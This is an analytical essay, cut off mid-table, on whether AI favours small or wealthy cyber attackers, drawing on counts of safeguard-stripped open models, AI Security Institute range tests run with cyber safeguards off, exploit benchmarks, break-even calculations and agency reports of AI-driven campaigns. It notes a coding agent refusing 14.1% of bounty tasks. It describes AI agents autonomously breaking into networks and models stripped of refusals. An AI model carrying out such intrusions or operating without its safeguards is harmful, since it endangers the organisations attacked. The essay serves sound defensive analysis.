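*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face as of 28 February 2026. A repository is a folder where someone publishes a model or a new version of one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of the site's downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further general training and 4% to compressed copies. Anyone who downloads a tuned model is relying on someone else's tuning.

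*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of models that people have altered to remove their safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the researchers found 3,471 original releases of such models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 blends of several models. Together these make up less than half a percent of the site's repositories. At least 1,055 accounts produced the original releases, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies.

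About a thousand publishers released tuned models in just over two years, which is far from everyone, though the number has grown quickly. After an automated tuning tool appeared in late 2025, the number of original models released rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the number of programs built on these models had started growing earlier, in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. Garcia and colleagues conclude that use depends more on convenience than on how many models people publish.

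They also found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and classed 411 as openly malicious, a label that covers fraud and other harmful content as well as hacking. The collection included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs for generating malware, which were conventional software wrapped around existing models rather than newly trained ones. A single family of models powered 30% of all the programs, which weakens the idea that many attackers' models would each find different flaws.

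Garcia and colleagues found 12,182 originals, copies and blends in total. In an earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face by August 2025, including compressed copies and blends. Their definition also included models that never had safeguards, such as an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral with more than 19 million downloads. The team checked a random sample of 84 models, and all of them fitted the definition. Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to sort their candidates and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. They also counted repositories, so the same model can appear several times.

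Neither count is a good measure of the number of attackers. A single modified model could serve any number of criminals, and thousands of others might serve people who want to write erotic fiction, which is a common use of them. Someone who tunes a model for break-ins also has no reason to publish it. The counts do show that modified models are easy to get, so an attacker who wants one doesn't need to know how to make it.

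SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the scanning company Censys, scanned the internet for publicly reachable machines that run open models through a popular program called Ollama. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it found 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, nearly half of them set up to let the model use software tools. A one-day snapshot in Censys' *Ollama Drama* had found only 21,100. The two counts differ in date and method, and a one-day snapshot misses any machine that is switched off at the time.

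The scans found only machines whose owners left them visible. A careful attacker would hide theirs, so the scans probably cover hobbyists and businesses better than criminals. They still confirm that a great many people run models without a provider monitoring their use.

### "Local" often means rented

Many of the machines in the one-day snapshot belonged to cloud companies such as Amazon and Hetzner, which rent out computers. People who want to run the strongest open models have little alternative to renting. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. At one byte per parameter, its parameters alone take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while a top graphics card for a home computer has about 32. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fill more than 40 of those cards. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud.

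A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. In Garcia and colleagues' collection, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of the largest of these. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore doesn't describe the models that people most often modify and run at home. AISI didn't test those models, and they are presumably much further behind.

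A small attacker thus has to choose between privacy and strength. A model that runs on a laptop is private but weak, while a strong open model needs either expensive chips or rented computers, whose owner has the customer's payment details and can close the account. A company that only rents out machines usually sees less of what a model does than one that runs the model as a service. An attacker who loses an account with one host can also run the same model at another, which isn't possible when only the maker offers it. Hosts therefore have some control over strong open models, but that control is spread among many of them, and one careless host may be enough to defeat it.

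### Do attackers bother to tune?

The limited evidence suggests that most small attackers don't tune their own models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found only 32 listings related to uncensored models. The malicious programs on GitHub mostly reuse other people's models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

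Tuning also makes little sense for a small group when new models arrive so quickly. Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 and had released K3.1 Pro's parameters by the end of November. A gang that spent those months tuning K3 would have had to more than double K3's score on Moonshot's exploit test to match K3.1 Pro, which anyone could then download for free.

Attackers who buy resold access to a commercial model get a stronger model months before an open one catches up, and they need no hardware. The provider can still spot the misuse and close the account, but that may not worry someone whose attack takes an afternoon. A group that plans to stay inside a victim's network for months has more reason to keep everything on machines it controls.

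Such a group is also the most likely to tune a model and the least likely to tell anyone. It would not advertise on a forum or upload the result to Hugging Face, so these studies would miss it. But a group with the skill, patience and hardware to tune a model well is hardly one of the small newcomers that the numbers argument is about. The important change for newcomers is that they can use a capable model without tuning it.

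## How well can AI attack in tests, and does money still buy an advantage?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a well-protected simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range. The 32-step range that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April imitated a small company with weak defences and contained a planted route for models to find, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no such route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute worked on Zero Energy for five months with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

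| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

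The conditions favoured the models. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

### What a simulated network leaves out

A customer using the public version of Astra would have a harder time getting it to do what it did on the range. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

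The lack of defenders probably matters more. A typical successful run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team that long to notice the intruder and cut it off. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection that matters most on a monitored network, was 52%, barely above the older model's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed.

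But many real networks have nobody watching them. The owner of the Japanese server in the React attacks took two days to notice the intruders. For a trailing-edge organisation with no security staff, a range without defenders is fairly realistic, and Zero Energy may be better protected than the organisation's own network. The result is a better guide to the danger to a small manufacturer than to a large bank. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

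Tests of single flaws have similar limits. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents had to turn known flaws into working attacks. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours each and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, but some attacks still worked. Familiarity with the flaws may also inflate scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The rebuilt test may be harder for other reasons, but it is closer to what an attacker faces when looking for flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

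Even a perfect score on a cyber range would demonstrate only some of the steps in a crime. The attacker also has to choose a victim, usually has to get into the network, and then has to turn that access into money.

### Breaking software and repairing it

A test that measures only attack can't show which side AI helps more. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both attack and defense on the same software. They set up 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents attempted three kinds of task: finding an unidentified flaw, exploiting a described flaw, and fixing a described flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

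The table shows results for three of the agents. The cost per success is an agent's total spending on a kind of task divided by its number of successes.

| Agent | Finding a flaw | Exploiting a described flaw | Fixing a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3-high | 5 of 40, $24.60 each | 19 of 40, $1.79 each | 36 of 40, $1.25 each |
| Claude Code | 2 of 40, $92.50 each | 23 of 40, $1.74 each | 35 of 40, $2.34 each |
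| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40, $101.50 each | 27 of 40, $2.33 each | 24 of 40, $2.75 each |

Once somebody had described a flaw, exploiting or fixing it cost a couple of dollars, but finding it cost more. The Codex agent in the table found flaws worth $3,720 in bounties and fixed flaws worth $14,152. The damage from an attack is harder to price than a bounty, and Zhang and colleagues put no dollar value on the exploits, so these amounts don't show that defence was more valuable than attack.

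The two commercial coding agents were better at repair than at attack, while the custom agents were more evenly balanced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents benefited from tools designed for editing code. The Codex agent with o3-high also refused to continue 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its attack score. The repair scores may be too high, since a fix could pass every check and still break something that wasn't tested.

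A newer study, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite balance. It tested agents on 541 real attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The agents worked on copies of the blockchain from just before each attack. The attack score was the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions go through. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on attack and 23.4% on repair.

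The stricter repair test explains much of the difference from BountyBench. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but only about half of those repairs also let legitimate users keep using the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but kept the contract working in 1.1% of cases. A defender has to stop the one failure an attacker needs without causing another. Many smart contracts also can't be changed after release, and only 94 of the 541 cases were suitable for the repair test.

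The results for cheap models matter more to small attackers. DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro scored 36.6% on attack at $0.37 per case, while GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% at $2.39. V4 Pro's attack score was therefore about a sixth lower than GPT-5.5's, but on repair it scored only 7.4%, more than two-thirds lower. GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, also fell further behind GPT-5.5 on repair (3.2%) than on attack (24.9%). If this holds for other kinds of software, low prices will help small attackers more than small defenders. That is far from certain, because a smart contract's code and money are both public, which makes it unusually well suited to automated theft.

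### When a search pays for itself

Attackers and defenders can have very different incentives to use the same tool, even at the same price. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) calculated how large this difference might be. Their system reproduced 26 of 36 past attacks on smart contracts in 432 runs, which cost $335 in total. They then imagined one attacker and one bounty hunter racing to check each new contract with this system.

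Let *c* be the cost of checking a contract, ρ the share of contracts with a usable flaw, and *V* the amount a thief could take from a flawed one. Each side wins the race half the time. A successful thief keeps all of *V*, while the bounty hunter receives only a fraction *b* of it. The expected profit per contract is therefore:

Attacker: ρ × *V*/2 − *c*

Bounty hunter: ρ × *bV*/2 − *c*

Gervais and Zhou put the cost at $3, the share of flawed contracts at 0.1% and the bounty at 10%. The attacker breaks even when *V* = 2*c*/ρ = $6/0.001 = $6,000. The bounty hunter breaks even at ten times that, $60,000. If flaws are ten times rarer, the break-even values rise to $60,000 and $600,000.

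The gap also grows over time. At these rates, finding one flaw takes about 1,000 checks and costs $3,000. A thief who steals $100,000 can pay for another 33,000 checks, but a bounty hunter who reports the same flaw earns $10,000, enough for only 3,300.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty. A contract's owner who runs the same checks protects the full value, so the owner breaks even at $6,000, as the thief does. Gervais and Zhou suggest either offering larger bounties or giving owners the tool. A company that would lose more from a break-in than the thief would gain has an even stronger reason to pay for checks. The calculation is a good argument against relying on outsiders who work for small rewards, but it isn't evidence that AI must favour attack.

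The break-even calculation also leaves out some costs, such as paying people to check results, and assumes that one side always finds the flaw. In the experiments, the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in only 54.2% of its runs. Allowing for this success rate raises the break-even points to about $11,000 and $111,000 but leaves their ratio unchanged.

With more attackers, each would earn less on average and the contract would be less safe, at least where there is enough money to keep them interested. Suppose ten attackers and one bounty hunter compete for each contract with equal chances. Together, the attackers win ten races out of 11, but each wins only one in 11 and needs $33,000 to break even. The bounty hunter needs $330,000.

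In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a similar search on contracts with no known flaws, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. The models found flaws in 0.07% of the contracts, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou had assumed.

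The search barely made a profit even with no competition. If a rival had exploited the flaws first half the time, the expected income would have been $1,847, and the search would have lost about $1,600. A real thief did use one of the flaws to take about $1,000, four days after the models found it. Both models found the same two flaws, even though different companies had trained them. Such overlap would cancel the advantage of having many searchers, but two flaws are too few to show how often it happens.

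Falling costs could soon make such searches worthwhile. Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model processed for each successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same percentage, it would be about $1,040, and the searcher would make money even after losing half the races.

### New attackers or stronger old ones?

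The economic calculations assume that anyone who can pay for a search can also carry it out. That depends on how much skill it takes. If AI mainly helps experts, it strengthens existing attackers, but if beginners can use it to complete whole attacks, there will be more attackers.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people at several skill levels, half with access to AI tools and half without. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND measured how many people completed three full attacks and found mostly no statistically significant benefit from AI at any skill level, and only limited evidence that novices gained more than others. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When almost nobody finishes, completion rates can't show much difference between the two groups, so AI may have helped people with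 parts of the work without getting them to the end.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from a competition that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents, which people supervised. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive than teams without it, but less-skilled teams with AI did worse. The results may partly reflect which teams entered with AI, since nothing suggests that the organiser assigned them at random. But they fit a familiar problem in which beginners who can't tell when an agent has gone wrong may waste hours following it.

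Newer agents seem to need less supervision. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) followed up RAND's earlier study with *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that the AI available in April 2026 had made attack skills much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. They compared agents with people, whereas the earlier study compared people who had AI with people who didn't. If the agent does nearly all the work, a study should measure what the agent can do rather than how well it advises a novice.

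The range result from December supports the same conclusion, because the two Astra models completed the attack with no human help. It does not show that a novice could have arranged the same attack on a real company, because the novice would also have to get hold of a capable model that doesn't refuse, set up the tools it needs, and deal with everything the range left out. But those tasks take less skill than breaking into a hardened network, and other criminals already sell help with several of them.

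Expertise may still improve the results. When Zhang and colleagues told their agents which category a flaw belonged to, the total value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. An experienced operator can sometimes make a good guess at the category. However, there are fewer than 1,000 categories, and Zhang and colleagues compare the hint to spending more computing power on the search. Someone with enough money could make up for some missing expertise by paying for agents to try many of the categories.

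### What extra money buys

In *Tipping the Scales* (September 2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the influential argument that computing costs would favour wealthy attackers. It noted that the most capable AI needs growing amounts of computing power to run. Defenders have to protect all their systems and may be unable to afford the best AI for every one, while an attacker can spend heavily on one valuable target.

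Suppose a thorough search of one system costs $10,000 and a company has 1,000 systems. The company must pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can pay $10,000 to search one. This favours attackers, especially rich ones, because only they can spend that much on a target that may have no usable flaw. If the price falls to $168 per system, the company still pays a thousand times as much as the attacker, but its total is $168,000, which many companies of that size could afford. Almost anyone could afford the attacker's $168.

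CNAS also points to an advantage that costs nothing. Defenders need reliable AI because an agent that makes mistakes can damage the systems it is meant to protect. Attackers who don't mind failed attempts or collateral damage can start using agents sooner, while they are still unreliable. A reckless individual may benefit more from this than a cautious state.

In several studies, spending more on an attempt helped. Gervais and Zhou let their models correct failed attempts, and o3-pro's success rate rose from 13.9% after one round to 54.2% after five. The second round added 23.6 percentage points, but the fifth added only 2.8. In the AI Security Institute's tests of narrower tasks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest ones within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that removing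 the limit would have pushed success rates too high for the institute's method to work.

A stronger model can also earn more from the same flaw. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus searched for every place where the flaw occurred. In Gervais and Zhou's experiments, o3-pro cost $3.59 per run on average, and Google's Gemini Flash cost about three cents. Flash succeeded in 15.3% of its runs, so each success cost roughly 20 cents, compared with $6.62 for o3-pro. But only o3-pro and o3 solved the case that accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that all the models took.

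A higher price doesn't guarantee a better attack, however. The most expensive agent in CyberChainBench, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost $14.92 per attack and scored 20.2%, while DeepSeek cost $0.37 and scored 36.6%. Xiao and colleagues found that repeated attempts add less to a strong model's earnings than they did a year earlier, because newer models more often find the best approach the first time. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. For a hard target, choosing a capable model seems to matter more than buying extra runs of a weaker one.

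The strongest models are closed, which gives large organisations another advantage. The institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards because it is a government body working with OpenAI. An ordinary customer can't get the same access just by paying, so the advantage depends on the maker's trust as well as on money. This helps defenders if makers choose well whom to trust, since a criminal gang can't ask for access openly the way a hospital or software company can.

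The cost of AI attacks is nevertheless falling quickly. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) estimated that each successful use of a known flaw cost $8.80 with GPT-4, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. That was a modest saving on a simple task. On Zero Energy, the median cost of breaking into a whole network fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

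Once a model succeeds every time against a network, more money can't improve the chance of success there and can only pay for attacks on other networks. At $168 per attack, an attacker with $10,000 could target about 60 networks and one with $10 million could target about 60,000, but each network would be just as vulnerable to the poorer attacker. Extra money and access to the best models should still matter against better-protected targets, where today's models still fail.

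Small attackers can't yet download a model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, but if open models stay four to seven months behind, one should be available by the middle of 2027.

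## Are there more attackers, or are the same attackers doing more?

Officials in Britain and Japan recorded a jump in cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026, and the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns around the world. None of them said how many people were behind the attacks. The rise supports the idea that the number of attackers now matters more than resources if newcomers caused it, but not if established gangs and spy agencies attacked more often.

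### What officials saw in the autumn

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving ready-made programs that guide AI agents through a break-in. Developers made these programs for security staff who test networks by attacking them. Criminals combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

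*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), written by the agency's chief technology officer, quotes the agency's description of the incidents. The agents tried to break into one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold that agents or people then used to go further. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, persistence and cost, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do.

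The NCSC saw many more attempts on the same old weaknesses, which counts against the prediction that attackers would exploit a greater variety of flaws.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Nippon.com says many of the breaches probably involved AI. But a break-in at one company that holds data for many clients can lead each client to file its own report, so the 830 reports may describe far fewer break-ins.

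The FBI's warning of 5 December gives no count of attackers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports the bureau as saying that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted governments, police forces and other critical organisations worldwide since at least October. The bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

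ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The FBI's warning was mainly about a free program that appeared in July and that attackers were misusing by August. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that 8,427 of the program's control panels were found exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after GitHub removed the program.

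This count of panels is probably the best published estimate from that autumn of how many operators there were, but it is a poor one. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, one person could run several, and a careful attacker would have hidden theirs. Still, it suggests that thousands of people, or at least hundreds, were trying a tool that had not existed six months earlier.

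### Little sign of a rise before September

The NCSC's annual figures run from September to August, so they end just before the surge. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals for the latest year, and the agency's previous review gives the totals for the year before.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed the agency's support | 429 | 337 |
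| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, but serious incidents fell by more than half. During the same year, AI models went from struggling on the AI Security Institute's ranges to completing one. Better attack skills in the laboratory evidently didn't immediately increase the number of serious incidents in Britain. The fall doesn't prove that Britain had become safer, because the figures cover only what victims report, and a few large campaigns can change the number of serious incidents sharply from one year to the next.

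Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, launched the review on 3 November and spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency described a rise that had begun in September.

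The two statements can be reconciled, because the first compares exploitation with the large number of newly found flaws, while the second describes attacks on weaknesses that attackers already knew about. The agency may also have recognised the pattern only in November, once enough victims had come forward.

### More attacks without more attackers

The total number of attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the average number of attacks each one makes:

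*T* = *N* × *a*

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a month, or 10,000 in all. If agents let each of them make 80 attempts, the total rises to 80,000 with no new attackers. If 7,000 new attackers join and everyone still makes ten attempts, the total is also 80,000. A regulator that counts only breaches can't tell these two cases apart.

The difference affects how many attempts the police can prevent through arrests. If they arrested 100 of the 1,000 busy attackers, they would prevent 8,000 attempts a month, a tenth of the total. If the same total came from 8,000 less active attackers, 100 arrests would prevent only 1,000.

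Recorded attacks can also rise faster than real ones. The NCSC says that the new programs are noisy and so easy to detect. If defenders noticed one in 20 of a careful person's attempts but half of an agent's, a switch from people to agents would multiply recorded attempts by ten even if the real number stayed the same. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the Japanese reports, which concern successful breaches, though victims may also discover a clumsy breach sooner than a quiet one. The NCSC warns that later programs may be stealthier, in which case recorded attacks could fall even as real attacks increased.

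In November, the NCSC described mostly an increase in *a*. It listed the agents' advantages over unaided people: they work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little. These advantages concern what each attacker can do. Low cost might also bring in new attackers, but the agency has published no evidence that it did.

### Campaigns by one person or a few

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic said an operation like this would otherwise have required a team.

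If AI lets one person do the work of a team of five, the other four might start their own operations or never become attackers. AI could therefore increase the number of attacks while reducing the number of people needed to carry them out.

Amazon reported a larger campaign in February 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, using commercial AI services for much of the work. Amazon judged that this was one person or a very small group with limited technical skill, although the amount of custom software would normally have suggested a well-funded team. The attacker got in through weak passwords and poor settings rather than any flaw in the firewalls themselves. In several organisations the attacker got further into the network, apparently to prepare for ransomware. When a target had better defences, the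 attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

This is the best documented case of a small, unskilled attacker operating on a scale that used to require more resources. The attacker succeeded because many targets were badly protected, and did poorly against the others. That is bad news for organisations that lag in security, but it doesn't mean that the attacker could have beaten a large defender.

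The same methods work for attackers with plenty of resources. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model against about 30 organisations and got into a few. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only a handful of times per target. If human labour limited the group, this would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. A state with hundreds of trained operators would gain far more attacks from this than a lone criminal.

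None of these campaigns depended on a model that the attackers had tuned or run themselves, although outsiders are less likely to hear about campaigns that do. The NCSC's mention of cheap open models is better evidence that freely available models matter, but the agency hasn't said what share of the incidents involved them.

### Are the newcomers real?

Some evidence points to a change in who can attack. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's data by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that people who would once have counted as unskilled or opportunistic were working at the technical level of much more capable attackers. The firm concludes that lack of skill now stops fewer would-be attackers. The data probably leave out many of the most capable attackers.

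Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have built it without AI. A seller like this can add more than one new attacker, because the customers need even less skill than the seller. In the same year, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had used ChatGPT to help them break into mobile phone accounts. Teenagers have been breaking into computers for decades, though, and a few arrests can't show that more of them are doing it.

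Counts of criminal groups appear to offer firmer evidence. The security company GuidePoint counted 124 named ransomware groups in 2025, 46% more than in 2024, while the number of victims that the groups named on their websites rose by 58%. The average number of victims per group therefore rose by only about 8%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the growth in victims came from additional groups, as we would expect if the numbers argument is right.

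The number of groups is an unreliable measure of the number of attackers, because a group is a brand name. When a gang breaks up, its members may start several new ones, and the count rises even though nobody new has joined. A gang can also change its name to escape police attention and be counted as new. Many groups rent their software to affiliates, outside partners who carry out the attacks and can work under several names. ISACA attributes the increase to the growth of ready-made criminal services, which is a more likely cause than AI because most of 2025 came before the cheap, capable agents that worried the NCSC.

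One entry in a list of ransomware groups can represent many people, and police rarely get a chance to count them. Britain's National Crime Agency had that chance in February 2024, when it took control of the systems of LockBit, then the best-known group. It found 194 affiliates, of whom 119 had negotiated with victims and up to 114 had apparently never received a ransom.

Those unsuccessful affiliates may be the people to watch. They had already decided to become criminals and had paid to join, so conscience and fear of prison weren't stopping them. If they lacked skill, cheap agents could turn many of them into effective attackers fairly quickly. Victims would then face more successful attacks, even though the attackers weren't new to crime. If they failed because victims refused to pay, better break-ins would help them less.

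Investigators usually have to identify attackers from the traces an attack leaves, and AI makes this harder. They used to recognise attackers partly by their habits, such as how they wrote code or the order in which they explored a network. When hundreds of people use the same free program with the same few models, their attacks may look alike, and investigators could mistake many people for one. They could also count one person as several, because an agent can write new code for every victim. Skill has also become a poor clue to identity, as the firewall campaign showed.

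Arrests eventually show who was responsible, but often years later, and only for the people the police can reach.

### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can also read the online forums where criminals trade tools and advice, and for several years they found little enthusiasm for AI. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (November 2023), the security company Sophos found only about 100 posts about AI on two forums, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many users distrusted the AI products on sale there, and some suspected they were frauds. When Sophos looked again in January 2025, attitudes had changed only slightly.

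*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a spring 2026 study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's large archive of forum posts to examine how offenders had taken up AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They found little sign of the wave of newly capable amateurs that many had predicted. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, and AI had more effect on activities that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

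In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues found that much of the work in the criminal economy is dull maintenance, such as keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints, and that boredom leads people to quit. A program that writes exploits doesn't do this work, but an agent that did might keep more people in the trade, which would raise the number of active attackers even if no more people joined.

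These studies deserve more weight than they usually get in discussions of AI and crime, because the forums are full of beginners, the people AI is supposed to turn into attackers. If AI had been doing this on a large scale by early 2026, some of them would surely have boasted about it. The studies' main weakness is that they all came before the free attack program of July 2026 and the rise that the NCSC saw from September. An attacker with a good agent may also have less need to ask strangers for help, so forums could become quieter as AI use spreads. Repeating the Cambridge study with posts from that autumn would be more informative than further warnings.

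### Who the NCSC expects to gain by 2028

The NCSC has changed its emphasis over time. In January 2024, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* forecast that AI would make it easier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and political activists to carry out attacks. Its May 2025 assessment predicted more frequent and more intense attacks. Its latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. Whitehouse quotes four of its main judgements, which use words that British intelligence analysts tie to fixed ranges of probability.

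| Judgement for the period to 2028 | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Many systems will remain vulnerable to AI tools that find and exploit weaknesses | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Attackers will use AI against known flaws in the old technology that runs critical infrastructure, and against AI tools installed there | Likely | 55–75% |
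| Someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |

This list puts states first and doesn't include novices. Constantin reports that the agency is also "almost certain" that AI will multiply what skilled attackers can do. In The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne calls China the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and says that it highly likely intends to. Since the agency's main concern is one of the world's richest states, it probably doesn't expect numbers of attackers to replace resources.

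The NCSC, however, is a national security agency, so it is more concerned with power stations than with dental practices. An attack that shuts down part of the electricity grid endangers the country more than a thousand small thefts, even if the thefts cost more in total. The NCSC's assessment is therefore better evidence about who could do the worst damage than about who will carry out most attacks. The ransomware forecast could include smaller attackers, since criminal gangs carry out most ransomware attacks.

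The agency doesn't think attackers will necessarily come out ahead. In its annual review, it argues that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can monitor and change them, provided they invest in doing so. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

The assessment also predicts that attackers will become less careful about being caught inside a network, because AI makes it easy to find another way in. Until now, attackers, especially spies, have kept quiet and limited the damage they do partly because they feared losing hard-won access. If that fear fades, the same number of attackers could do considerably more harm.

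## What do the counts of known flaws show?

Flaws are much easier to count than attackers, because attackers hide, while many of the flaws that researchers find are listed in a public register. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the number of new entries, called CVEs, for every month since 2020. The register gained 47,801 entries in 2025 and 100,928 in 2026 by 21 November. In the table, serious flaws are those rated high or critical, the top two severity levels.

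| Month | All new CVEs, 2025 | All new CVEs, 2026 | Serious flaws, 2025 | Serious flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
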